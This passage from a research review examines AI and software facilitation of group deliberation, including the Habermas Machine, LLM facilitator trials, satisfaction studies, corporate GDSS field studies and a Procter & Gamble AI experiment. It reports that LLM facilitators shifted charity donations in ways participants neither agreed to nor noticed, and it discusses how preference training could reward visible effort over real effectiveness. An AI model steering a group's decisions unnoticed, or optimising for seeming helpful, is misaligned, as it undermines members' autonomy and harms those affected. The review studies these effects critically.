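The most basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. In Volpe's reading, people need some shared understanding before they can have the right kind of discussion. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each contain a view of what deliberation is for. The three-person example shows how the voting rule can do this, since changing it changed the winner.

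The developers reply that a group statement can record a disagreement. People may endorse it because it fairly describes what they still dispute, and use it as a starting point for later proposals. This answers part of Volpe's objection, but the system selects statements by predicted approval, and a precise account of a dispute may win less approval than a vaguer one. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for approval in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

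Another objection is that people who do not meet have little chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational parts of democracy. Private mediation spares people the pressure of an audience, but a team that has to work together afterwards may need trust more than a well-written statement. The system also does not check facts, so if all five people are wrong about what a policy costs, it can write a false statement that they all endorse.

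The 2026 paper proposes several improvements without testing them. Participants could see the reward model's predictions and correct them, which would have solved Cara's problem. For a thousand people, the system could write statements for 100 tables of ten, combine the tables into ten clusters and then combine the clusters, letting people inspect the result at each level. The reward model's predictions may also be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English. A general-purpose model would not necessarily solve this, since the small, specially trained reward model outperformed a much larger prompted model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, that comparison dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger.

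*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limitation. A machine can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, which saves time but relies more on prediction. In the original experiments, people ranked the statements themselves, so they could at least reject the machine's choice in favour of another.

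### The charity trial

The Habermas Machine used models trained on thousands of people's preferences and kept participants apart. Parisi and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested ordinary language models in a live chat. They ran two studies in November 2025, which 879 people completed. Groups of three discussed how to divide money among three charities at a time, until they had covered all nine. The researchers then distributed $7,200 according to the groups' decisions.

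In each round, members divided an imaginary budget alone, chatted for five minutes, then divided it alone again. The researchers calculated how closely the three members' allocations matched, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 25 is what chance would produce. Their main outcome was the change in this score. Participants knew that groups that agreed more had more influence on the real donations.

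The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini as facilitators in 68 groups. The second used only Gemini, in 225 groups. Each group had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that followed a set of principles. The facilitator that followed principles looked for common failures of discussion, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and responded to them.

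Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, although the estimated effects were consistently positive and participants preferred having a facilitator. The second study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.19), so it probably did not miss a moderate one on this task. But groups had little room to improve, because the median score after discussion was already 91 in the first round. Members also had the same information and a reason to agree, so the trial provides little evidence about groups whose members have conflicting interests, as Watson's students did.

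The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator than in unfacilitated rounds, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33 points each of the three charities would get in an equal split. Gemini also appeared to increase donations to an animal welfare charity in the first study, but that comparison is weaker because the study had no unfacilitated rounds.

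Parisi and colleagues describe the steering analysis as exploratory. They chose the size of the trial to test for effects on consensus, and each charity appeared in only about 75 groups per condition. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women are significant at *p* < 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them. However, if the researchers treated each member's allocation as a separate observation, the test would overstate the evidence, because people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers.

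They trace the shifts to the way facilitators repeated people's proposals. Suppose two members want to give a charity 40% and the third wants to give it 10%. Without a facilitator, the third might give way. A summary that lists all three figures makes 10% look as established as 40%, and the group may settle on the average, 30%. The charity would then lose ten percentage points, although the model had no preference about it.

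This explanation comes from reading transcripts, and it fits poorly with the larger shift under the principles facilitator, because the researchers associate the repetition especially with the summarising facilitator. Asking for reasons may also have influenced the allocations. A trial could test the explanation by having the facilitator in a random half of the groups repeat only proposals that at least two members support.

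Even if the explanation is right, the shift was not necessarily harmful. A facilitator that keeps one person's proposal under discussion gives a minority more influence, much as the Habermas Machine's revised statements did, and Tessler and colleagues consider that a strength of their system. The shift in the charity trial is troubling because participants had not agreed to it and would have had difficulty noticing it.

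### Judging a decision that has no right answer

Extra agreement can be misleading on tasks with an answer key. In the hiring trial, facilitators increased unanimous votes for the wrong candidates as well as the right one. When there is no answer key, researchers often measure consensus instead, but a group can agree because one member gave in or because everyone was tired.

Researchers could still judge these decisions by standards outside the group. The facts in a group's reasoning can be right or wrong even when its choice is a matter of values, so experts could check whether a statement about the voting age describes the law and the evidence correctly. For the charity task, researchers could give some participants detailed, balanced information about all nine charities and time to think, then compare the groups' allocations with those participants' choices. If a facilitator moved groups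 closer to these informed choices, that would be much stronger evidence that it had helped.

Another check is to ask members a week later, away from the group and the facilitator, whether they would still choose the same option. If so, their agreement probably reflected what they thought. A committee could easily do this before signing a contract. It would be especially useful for the Habermas Machine, whose participants gave their final positions at the end of the same session.

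A decision should also depend more on the members than on the tool. Researchers could give the machine the same opinions ten times and see how often the winning statement takes the same position, or assign similar groups to different models and compare their allocations. If a charity's share depends on which company's model ran the meeting, something other than the members' values is deciding it. Consistent results would not prove the decisions were good, because a model with a consistent bias could also produce them. Comparing several models would reveal that bias only if they did not share it.

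## Satisfaction and other reports from participants

When a decision has no right answer, researchers often ask the people who made it how the meeting went. Their answers are good evidence of how they felt and whether they would use the tool again, but poor evidence of how well the group decided. People have enjoyed sessions that produced fewer ideas, and in one trial of LLM facilitators, participants' ratings of the discussion stayed about the same while the results improved.

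### What participants can report

Studies use "satisfaction" for several things, including how people feel about the way the meeting ran (*satisfaction with the process*) and how they feel about what it produced (*satisfaction with the outcome*). A committee might find a meeting tedious but like the travel policy it produced, or work hard and fairly on a budget without closing the gap. A single question about satisfaction would not distinguish these cases.

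People also form beliefs about how well their group performed, and these, unlike feelings, can be wrong. To judge performance, members would need to know what the group could have achieved, including the ideas they would have had alone and the facts that nobody mentioned, but they usually know neither. In the experiment by Graetz and colleagues, for example, members agreed with their group's ranking even when it was wrong.

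Questionnaires often mix feelings with beliefs. Many experiments used questions that Green and Taber published in 1980, most of which concern matters such as efficiency, coordination and understanding. Someone can think a meeting was efficient without having enjoyed it.

### Enjoyment and output

Enjoyment and output can separate, as when Gallupe's interacting groups felt better about brainstorming than nominal groups without producing more ideas.

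Paulus and colleagues (1995), in *Performance and Perceptions of Brainstormers in an Organizational Setting*, found a wider gap among company employees who worked together daily and had considerable training in teamwork. The employees brainstormed about a problem from their own jobs, both alone and in groups of four. Groups produced only about half as many ideas as the same number of people working alone, yet people rated their own performance more highly after working in a group. They also believed they would brainstorm better in a group than alone, a mistake that familiarity and training had evidently not corrected.

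Bernard Nijstad and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked hundreds of students, alone or in groups of various sizes, for ways to bring more tourists to Utrecht. Those in groups were more satisfied with their performance. The researchers' explanation, as summarised in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, is that people working alone notice every time they fail to think of anything, whereas group members notice fewer of their own failures because others are talking. Another possible reason is that people in groups have trouble telling their own ideas from other people's and, wanting to think well of themselves, take too much credit.

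Both mechanisms could also operate when people type. When colleagues' ideas keep appearing on the screen, a member's stretches without ideas may be as hard to notice as they are in conversation.

### Satisfaction Attainment Theory

Pooled reviews disagree about whether a GDSS makes people more or less satisfied. Satisfaction Attainment Theory is an attempt to explain why. Under this theory, satisfaction is a good feeling about a meeting and depends on whether the meeting advanced the person's own goals.

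People go into a meeting with several goals in mind, each with some value to them and some chance of success. The meeting changes these values and chances, and the theory calls a person's sense of the overall change *perceived net goal attainment*. One simple way to write it is

change = Σ<sub>g</sub> (*v′<sub>g</sub>* *p′<sub>g</sub>* − *v<sub>g</sub>* *p<sub>g</sub>*),

where *v<sub>g</sub>* and *p<sub>g</sub>* are the value and likelihood of goal *g* before the meeting, and the primes mark the same quantities afterwards.

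Suppose a department head wants approval to hire an analyst, which she values at 10 and thinks is 30% likely. She also wants to be home for dinner, which she values at 4 and thinks is 90% likely. The meeting approves the post but runs until nine, so she misses dinner. Her net change in expected value is 10 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.9 = 3.4, so she should leave pleased. If she had been 95% sure of the post beforehand, the change would be 10 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.9 = −3.1, and she should leave annoyed, even though the meeting and its decision were the same.

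The theory suggests two reasons for the conflicting results. Students who list uses for an old spark plug have no stake in the task, so better software cannot advance their goals. Consistent with this, most laboratory comparisons find no significant difference in satisfaction. Researchers who combined satisfaction with the process and with the outcome in one measure may also have averaged effects that differed in direction.

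The theory's developers tested it on 156 Dutch professionals, in 11 groups of 7 to 25 people, who used Arizona's GroupSystems software in meetings that mattered to them. The questionnaire, which 151 of them completed in full, had five questions each on progress towards goals, satisfaction with the outcome and satisfaction with the process. Perceived progress explained 72% of the variation in satisfaction with the outcome and 41% of the variation in satisfaction with the process. Satisfaction with the outcome explained another 6% of the variation in satisfaction with the process, which fits the idea that people like a procedure partly because they like its result.

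These percentages probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone answered all fifteen questions on the same form, and a person who felt good about a meeting may be more likely to say that it served their goals. Every meeting in the study used the software, so the study cannot show whether the software raised satisfaction. It also did not measure the quality of any decision.

If the theory is right, members' satisfaction should often differ from the quality of their decision. A group that picks the option everyone already wanted will leave its members content, even in a hidden-profile task, where that option is wrong. A devil's advocate who talks them out of it improves the decision but may leave them less satisfied.

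### Felt and measured participation

One of the most common claims for this software is that it makes participation more equal. Researchers have measured this either by counting each member's comments or by asking members how equal the discussion seemed. *Observation versus Perception in the Conceptualization and Measurement of Participation Equality* compares the two measures in an experiment with 258 business students in 33 groups of seven or eight. The groups discussed nine charitable projects for 30 minutes, either face to face, by typing under their real names, or by typing under pen names. Each student ranked the projects before and after the discussion.

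| | Face to face | Typing, real names | Typing, pen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in number of comments (0 = perfectly equal) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Felt equality (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Satisfaction with the decision (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Rise in consensus (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Groups that typed participated more equally and felt more equal, but they were no more satisfied on average, and their consensus rose by less than half as much.

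Perceived and measured equality of participation shared only 10.8% of their variance, and the researchers concluded that perceptions depended mainly on things other than behaviour. They suggested that members concentrate on the task during a discussion and do not count who speaks, and that members may regard listening as participation. Someone who spoke on the one project she cared about may also feel that she participated equally, even if she wrote a tenth of the comments.

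Part of the gap may arise, though, because each group has only one score for measured equality, which cannot explain why members of the same group answered differently. Only 14% of the variation in felt equality was between groups, so 10.8% may be most of what any group-level score could explain. A group's average answer could therefore be a fair guide to how evenly people contributed, even though one member's answer is a poor one.

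Satisfaction depended even less on which group a participant was in. Group membership accounted for about 6% of the variation in satisfaction with the decision and 3% of the variation in satisfaction with the process, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Members of the same group rated their discussion hardly more alike than people from different groups did.

Earlier studies may conflict partly because they measured equality differently. Several that counted contributions found that more equal groups were less satisfied with the process, possibly because more opinions led to more disagreement. One that asked members for their own impressions found that people who perceived more equality were more satisfied with the decision. However, a person whose views prevailed could easily rate both the equality and the decision highly.

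### Questionnaires in the three LLM trials

The city, hiring and charity trials all asked participants for their opinions, but the questions and comparisons differed.

| | City trial | Hiring trial | Charity trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person experienced | One condition | One condition | Three rounds under different conditions |
| Ratings of the group or discussion | No difference | No difference | About 4.5 out of 5, with or without a facilitator |
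| Workload | No difference | No difference | Not measured |
| Ratings of the facilitator | Model better than a person at drawing out and combining information, but more distracting | Shared facilitator above private ones on seven of eight questions | 4.0 out of 5 for making the discussion more productive |
| Preference | Mostly whatever they had just had | More willing to reuse a shared facilitator than a private one | A facilitator over none |
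| Results | More facts, no better choices | More unanimous votes for the right candidate | No significant gain in consensus |

Participants' ratings of their groups hardly changed in any of the trials, regardless of the results. The clearest case is the hiring trial, in which facilitated groups did better. When surveyed directly about whether they had pooled information and weighed the options, their members answered no differently from those in other groups. A company that evaluated this facilitator only by asking staff how their meetings went would have missed the improvement.

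Participants were more accurate about specific things they could see. In the city trial, they rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out information, and the transcripts support that rating. But the rating did not indicate how good the decision was.

Participants' preferences seem to have depended heavily on experience. Alsobay and colleagues asked people which kind of facilitation they would want if they repeated the task, and most chose the kind they had just had. The researchers had assigned the conditions at random, so the groups should not have differed in their preferences beforehand. The preference probably came from the experience, or from the question, which reminded people what they had been given. People who had worked with the model were open to either kind of facilitator, while those who had worked with a human were noticeably less willing to try a model.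 A survey of staff who have never used an LLM facilitator may therefore be a poor predictor of how they would feel after trying one.

In the hiring trial, people rated the shared facilitator 0.25 to 0.56 points higher than the private ones on a five-point scale, although groups with either version were equally accurate. The largest difference was in the feeling of collaborating with the facilitator. Seven of the eight differences were significant, all except the one for raising useful alternatives. Testing eight questions makes chance findings more likely, and four of the seven would remain significant after a strict (Bonferroni) correction.

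Some of the gap may reflect what people could see. One question was whether the facilitator did a good job of encouraging participants to share information, but a member with a private facilitator saw only their own messages and could not tell whether it had nudged anyone else. Participants disliked this, and one complained that the model "had different responses for every group member". By contrast, someone with the shared facilitator wrote that "it seemed to understand me more than my teammates did".

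### The "illusion of inclusion"

Each person in the charity trial experienced all the conditions, and Parisi and colleagues report a significant preference for having a facilitator. When participants explained their choice, those who preferred the summarising facilitator mostly praised the structure it gave (141 mentions), and those who preferred the principles facilitator praised its questions (134). Participants mentioned inclusivity 196 times across the two facilitators. One person wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

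The transcripts show no such change. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in how many messages the three members sent. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles one, each with a standard error of about 0.2. Members also sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15. The researchers call this mismatch between participants' reports and the transcripts an "illusion of inclusion".

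That name may be too strong. After each round, participants also rated whether they had felt heard and understood, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. These ratings, like the transcripts, show little change, which contrasts with the reasons people later gave for their preference. Perhaps they remembered a visible gesture, such as the model inviting a quiet member to speak, and offered it as an explanation. Inclusion can also mean more than an equal number of messages, since a person who writes little may still value hearing their point summarised correctly. The city trial produced the opposite pattern, in which quiet members contributed more but participants rated their groups no higher.

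The preference for facilitation may be weaker than it sounds. Among people who preferred the round without a facilitator, 239 comments said that the group already agreed. If each comment came from a different person, at least 35% of the 675 participants preferred that round, though the figure would be lower if some people made the remark more than once. People had two facilitated rounds to choose from and only one without a facilitator, so 33% would have preferred the unfacilitated round if they had chosen at random.

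Participants who said the allocations mattered to them were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32) and somewhat more likely to prefer the principles facilitator (0.22). Satisfaction Attainment Theory would predict roughly this, because help with a discussion is more valuable to people with a stake in it. The most common complaint about the summarising facilitator was that it interrupted too much.

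### Tuning models on preference

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. Parisi and colleagues argue that in group settings this training would reward facilitators for seeming effective without making them more effective.

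Their comparison of three models shows how that could happen.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's words per discussion | 226 | 539 | 579 |
| Members' messages per discussion | 12.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| "Made the discussion more productive" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| "Felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Rise in consensus score | 27.9 | 26.2 | 17.3 |

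Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku. Yet groups with Haiku talked more among themselves, felt at least as well heard and, on average, gained the most consensus. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, so the table does not show that Haiku was the better facilitator. But participants seem to have given the models credit for visible effort. A developer who trained a model on these preferences could make it talk more and leave the group less time to talk.

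The trial did not train any model, so this remains a prediction. It also measured preferences after five-minute discussions, when some of the appeal may have been novelty. Users who had to read 500 words from a facilitator at every weekly meeting might soon prefer the quieter model, and their preferences would then be a better training signal.

Parisi and colleagues suggest training facilitators on group results instead of individual preferences. Hidden-profile tasks would suit this, because a program can score the group's choice. Developers could also keep only the facilitators that improve decisions on tasks with known answers, then choose the one that people like best.

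### Why satisfaction still matters

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* justifies its usability survey on the grounds that a facilitator helps only the groups that use it, and that users' experience predicts whether they will adopt a tool and keep using it. Earlier researchers made the same argument about the older software after seeing that people who found it unpleasant might not use it again.

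In a hypothetical example, a private and a shared facilitator each raise the chance of a good decision by 20 percentage points. If staff leave the private one switched on in 40% of meetings and the shared one in 70%, the average gains across all meetings are 8 and 14 points, so the more popular version helps nearly twice as much. The hiring trial comes close to this situation, with equal accuracy and unequal ratings. But participants only said they would use the facilitator again, and none of the three trials observed whether anyone did.

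This argument works only if the tool helps in the first place. A facilitator can also do harm, as when those in the charity trial steered money away from one charity. If people like such a facilitator, more groups will use it, and they will be less inclined to check what it does to their decisions.

Satisfaction also affects whether people accept a decision. In the 2005 experiment on structured conflict, for example, consensus groups accepted their decisions more readily than groups that had debated. Research on fair procedures finds that people care about having a voice, being acknowledged and being treated with respect. These feelings matter in practice when a committee has to carry out its own decision.

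On a question of values, members' satisfaction with the outcome is arguably part of what makes the decision good. This is most true when the decision affects only the members, as when colleagues plan their own work schedule. In the charity trial, the people most affected were those the nine charities serve, who were not given the questionnaires.

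## Field studies in organisations

Companies that tried the software in their own meetings reported much better results than laboratories did. Fjermestad and Hiltz (2000), in *Case and field studies of group support systems*, reviewed 38 such studies and found that a GDSS improved on manual or other methods in 91.5% of cases. They put the corresponding laboratory figure at 16.6%. Their field collection later grew to 54 studies.

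The 91.5% figure probably counts separate results, since no whole number of studies out of 38 gives that percentage. One enthusiastic company could therefore have supplied several of them. The figure also combines results on effectiveness, efficiency, consensus, usability and satisfaction. In the pooled experiments, groups using the software took longer and agreed less, so the field and laboratory findings differ in the direction of some effects as well as their size.

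### How companies estimated the savings

IBM was the first company to install an electronic meeting room, at its plant in Owego, New York, according to Kirkpatrick (1992) in the Fortune article *Here Comes the Payoff from PCs*. Researchers from Arizona, who had designed the software, measured its effects there in 1987. In *Group support systems in practice*, Nunamaker, Vogel and colleagues describe a study at an IBM site that used questionnaires before and after each session, facilitators' observations and follow-up interviews. They calculated that the software saved 56% of the working hours.

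IBM had an unusually good baseline for measuring savings. Teams at Owego met regularly to solve quality problems on the factory floor, and IBM kept records of how long they took. Robert Briggs, who worked for the company that sold Arizona's software, described the case in a talk in Noor and Malone's *Advanced Group Support Systems and Facilities* (1999), the proceedings of a NASA workshop. In the first year, thirty teams followed a procedure built around the software and used, on average, 50% less labour and 90% fewer calendar days. IBM suspected a fluke and studied six more sites the following year, where the savings were slightly larger. By 1990, Grohowski, McGoff and colleagues reported 33 sites, more than 15,000 users and an average improvement of 55% in *Implementing electronic meeting systems at IBM*.

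Earlier teams are a better standard than a guess, but besides the new software, the thirty teams had a procedure designed for their kind of problem, and IBM was tracking their progress. A team that spends half the hours in a tenth of the days also works five times as many hours on the project each day. Much of the saving in days therefore came from concentrating the work, which a company could do without the software by clearing everyone's diary.

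Boeing's study used a weaker baseline, comparing what managers did with the software to what they said they would have done without it. Brad Quinn Post, who managed the company's use of IBM's version of the software, ran the study himself. It covered 64 meetings with about 1,000 participants. *A Business Case Framework for Group Support Technology* (Post, 1992) lists its measures as efficiency, quality, effectiveness, customer satisfaction and decision making. According to Kirkpatrick, the average meeting saved $6,700, mostly in staff time, and projects took 91% less time from start to finish. In one project, engineers, machinists and managers designed a standard control system for machine tools in 35 days, which managers said would normally take more than a year.

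The calculation behind such a figure is

saving = 1 − (actual time ÷ estimated time without the software),

so an error in the estimate passes straight into the result. Suppose a team spends 45 hours on a plan and its manager says the job would otherwise have taken 100. The saving is 55%. If the job would really have taken 70 hours, the saving is 36%, and if it would have taken 50, only 10%. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, so the manager's error could also run the other way. Boeing had no means of telling, because each project happened only once.

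*Field study into the organizational application of group support systems* (1997) reports that productivity rose 55% at a large insurance firm, in both working hours and project length, with bigger gains in larger projects. If productivity means output per hour, a 55% rise cuts the hours for a given job by about 35%, which would be a smaller gain than IBM's. The figure again depends on a judgement about how long the same work would have taken without the software.

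### Why field and laboratory results differ

*Experience at IBM with group support systems* (1989) reported overwhelmingly positive results that contradicted some laboratory findings. In *A Comparison of Laboratory and Field Research*, Dennis, Nunamaker and Vogel (1990) argued that the laboratory and field findings are consistent because they come from different situations. They identified 24 potentially important differences in the organisation, the group, the task and the software's setting.

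If those differences explain the gap, field studies with a comparison group should find large benefits too. Dennis presented some evidence on this at the NASA workshop, from a meta-analysis that included only studies comparing groups with and without the software. Almost all of them were laboratory experiments, but the results of the few field studies did not differ significantly from the rest. The lack of a control group therefore probably explains much of the gap, although a test with so few field studies could easily miss a real difference.

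Task length may affect whether the software saves time. Most of the tasks Dennis analysed took half a day or less. Suppose a group needs 20 minutes to learn the software and then finishes the work in 25% less time. A one-hour task will take 65 minutes, but a sixteen-hour task will take 12 hours and 20 minutes, a saving of 23%. The insurance firm's larger gains on larger projects fit this account. So does Dennis's study of 18 US Defense Department task forces, in which the software cut the time by 75% on projects of five days or longer. But when he studied six project teams in a hospital over seven weeks, the teams with the software spent more time in meetings, though they also produced better work. Dennis believed the software saved time on long tasks but said he could not prove it.

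Boeing's meetings were also larger, averaging about 16 people, while most laboratory groups had five or fewer. In Dennis's pooled results, small groups took longer with the software than without it, and large groups took about the same time. Size can therefore explain why the software didn't slow the field groups, but not why they finished in half the time.

Companies also tended to provide a facilitator and a planned agenda along with the software. Vogel, Nunamaker and colleagues (1989), in *Electronic Meeting System Experience at IBM*, called facilitation training a critical requirement. At the insurance firm, success depended on turning the meeting's objectives into a structured agenda, encouraging members to take part and giving them time to digest the results. A good chair could do all of this without a computer, and the pooled experiments link facilitation with better decisions. *An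 Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* separated the influence of the software from that of the facilitator by assigning 48 groups to have one, the other, both or neither. The company studies instead compared meetings that had both with whatever the company had done before.

Reliance on participants' opinions only partly explains the gap between field and laboratory results. Satisfaction and usability count towards the 91.5%, but IBM's main result concerned working hours. Laboratory researchers also ask participants for their opinions and usually find no difference in satisfaction. The employees' enthusiasm must therefore come from something else, such as the new room replacing a tedious meeting.

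Companies could choose which meetings to move to the new room, and Dennis's advice on planning a pilot shows how much that choice matters. For a pilot to succeed, he suggested choosing a large group that is noticeably dissatisfied with its current methods and giving it an idea-generation task lasting a day or more. For a pilot to fail, he suggested a small group, unfamiliar software, an unfamiliar task, a web connection and no facilitator. Apart from the web connection, his conditions for failure describe many of the laboratory experiments. His conditions for success also favour the software unfairly, because a group at its most dissatisfied is likely to improve somewhat whatever it tries next.

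Some of the researchers also had an interest in good results. Jay Nunamaker, a co-author of several of the IBM studies, became chief executive of Ventana, the company that sold Arizona's software, and IBM sold its own version under licence. Post was evaluating a project that he managed. These interests don't make their figures wrong. Companies also had little reason to publish failed pilots, and this selection, along with weak baselines, could account for most of the difference between 16.6% and 91.5%. The size and length of the tasks better explain any time that companies really saved.

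### Why use stayed limited

If Boeing's estimate was right, the most expensive software licence that Kirkpatrick mentions, IBM's at $50,000 for one meeting room, would have paid for itself in eight meetings. Yet Grudin (2004) observed in *Return on Investment and Organizational Adoption* that few organisations adopted the systems widely.

The costs were easier to see than the savings. A company had to pay for the licence, the computers and usually a facilitator, whom the Ventana and IBM systems virtually required. IBM also rented out its rooms for $2,000 to $7,000 a day. The savings were mostly employees' hours, spread over many departments, and did not give a manager money to pay for the next year's licence.

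Grudin doubts that such calculations determine whether organisations adopt a technology. In his main case, a large American house builder, about half of the 250 or so people who did drafting acquired a second monitor over two years, although nobody had measured the benefit. A vice-president had championed the idea against the IT department's objections and handled the technical problems himself. Grudin thought this arrangement could not last. An electronic meeting room with a single enthusiastic sponsor is just as vulnerable if that person changes jobs.

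Meetings also serve purposes that can't be measured by counting hours or ideas. Grudin retells the story of a medical technology company whose founder called a session with staff from several levels. Half an hour in, someone anonymously criticised the interface of a new system. The founder pounded on his computer, demanded to know who had written the comment and, when nobody answered, ended the meeting. He had believed the software would improve performance but had not expected an open challenge to his standing. Anonymity can also discourage inventive employees who want credit for their ideas. Citing Dennis and Reinicke, Grudin argues that the status and social contact people get from an ordinary meeting can outweigh a substantial gain in performance.

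Later studies tracked what happened to systems after they were installed. *Organizational Adoption and Diffusion of Electronic Meeting Systems* (2001) describes a large company where Lotus Notes, a shared database and email program, and NetMeeting, an online conferencing tool, spread fairly well while GroupSystems spread slowly. The company could evidently adopt new software, but this kind was harder to adopt. One person can start using a shared database, whereas a GroupSystems session needs a room, a facilitator and a group willing to meet in a new way.

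*A tale of two cities* compares two organisations that had introduced a GDSS. One developed a growing, self-sustaining community of users, and the other did not. The study explains the difference with the Technology Transition Model, which considers how often users perceive economic, cognitive, emotional, political, social and physical value in a system. A department might save forty hours by using the software at its annual planning retreat and still drop it, because staff forget how it works between retreats. A smaller benefit that people notice every week may do more to keep a tool in use.

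### Scripts instead of expert facilitators

Briggs concluded from such cases that teams tended to give up the software if they used it only for one-off problems, and to continue if they found a task to repeat with it. He advised organisations to choose such a task, keep the procedure simple, write it down and train people in it, so that the procedure would survive when staff moved on.

His clearest example is a planning group aboard the USS Coronado, an American command ship, which proposed courses of action as situations arose. With a repeatable procedure, the group took 30 minutes instead of 90 and considered many more options. The baseline is stronger than Boeing's because the group did the same kind of work before and after, though the account comes from the vendor. Intelligence analysts on the ship also cut their reporting cycle from half an hour to under a minute, but this is harder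 to credit to group decision software. They had previously walked between decks to read paper logbooks, so any shared electronic log would have helped.

Collaboration engineering, the school behind the FastFocus script, turned this advice into a method. An expert designs a procedure, and employees with modest training run it repeatedly. Kolfschoten, Niederman and colleagues distinguish the process support that such groups need from technology support, and note that both involve design work. A script suits a recurring task, such as a monthly risk review, better than an unusual decision for which no script exists. An LLM facilitator could adapt to an unusual decision without a specialist present, but it would not have eased the founder's displeasure at the criticism.

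### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a controlled test of the kind the early company studies lacked. Between May and July 2024, employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for new products, packaging or marketing for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned 791 of them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together over Microsoft Teams. Participants assigned to use the chatbot had an hour of training before they began.

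Experts who did not know how each solution was produced scored its quality from 1 to 10. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone, AI | Pair, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Among the top 10% of solutions | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
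| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Rise in positive emotions, relative to working alone without AI | 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that a person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. People with AI, pairs without AI and pairs with AI all beat people working alone without AI, by between 6% and 10% of the quality score. These gains are modest beside the savings of half or more that companies reported in the 1990s, though the companies mostly measured time rather than quality.

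For groups, the comparison that matters most is between pairs with AI and pairs without it. Quality was 0.15 standard deviations higher for pairs with AI, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.40, so the effect could be anything from slight harm to a benefit as large as the one for individuals. Because AI raised quality by 0.37 for individuals and 0.15 for pairs, Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60% of the gain for individuals came from AI doing what a human partner would otherwise do. They call this split indicative, but even that may be too strong, since the gap between 0.37 and 0.15 could be due to chance.

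Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding solution. They did so significantly more often than individuals without AI, but their lead over pairs without AI could again be due to chance (*p* = 0.19).

Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, and many participants kept more than three-quarters of the model's sentences, so the scorers may have been responding partly to polish. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that longer solutions did not score higher among people without AI, and that AI improved the short initial ideas too. The second reply is stronger, because the solutions written without AI were too short to show how scorers would treat a 900-word answer.

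The experiment also tested idea generation and idea selection separately. Everyone produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The AI groups still ended up with better ideas because all five of theirs were better. Perhaps the chatbot's agreeable tone discouraged criticism, or people judged ideas less carefully when they had not thought of them. Participants also may not have consulted the chatbot about the choice. The result resembles the hidden-profile experiments, in which better material did not lead to better judgement.

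Pairs without AI tended to write either technical or commercial solutions, which suggests that one partner's outlook had prevailed. Pairs with AI more often mixed the two, which looks like a reduction in process loss. But people working alone with AI also wrote mixed solutions more often, so the chatbot may have supplied the missing expertise without changing how the partners dealt with each other.

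The main difference from facilitation is that Procter & Gamble's chatbot wrote much of the content itself. Participants also worked in pairs for a day, mostly with strangers, on a task with no right answer. The experiment shows that AI can improve what employees submit, but it provides little evidence on whether a model could help an established committee of eight choose between two suppliers.

It also leaves out the comparison with people working separately, which caused so much trouble for electronic brainstorming. Two people who work separately produce two solutions, and a company can keep the better one. If quality scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two solutions from people working alone without AI would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, more than double the gain from pairing them. The true advantage would be smaller, because some of the spread in scores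 reflects disagreement among the experts and the company would have to recognise the better solution. The researchers could make this comparison with their existing data by drawing random pairs from the 154 people who worked alone.

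## Use by AI governance bodies and alignment research teams

No controlled study appears to have tested a machine facilitator in an AI governance body or a team doing alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend). The published trials of LLM facilitators used members of the public or students. The nearest evidence comes from companies and governments using software to collect and sort public opinion, and from experiments on AI help for individual reviewers and decision-makers. Any claim about how a facilitator would affect an expert board or a research team is therefore an inference.

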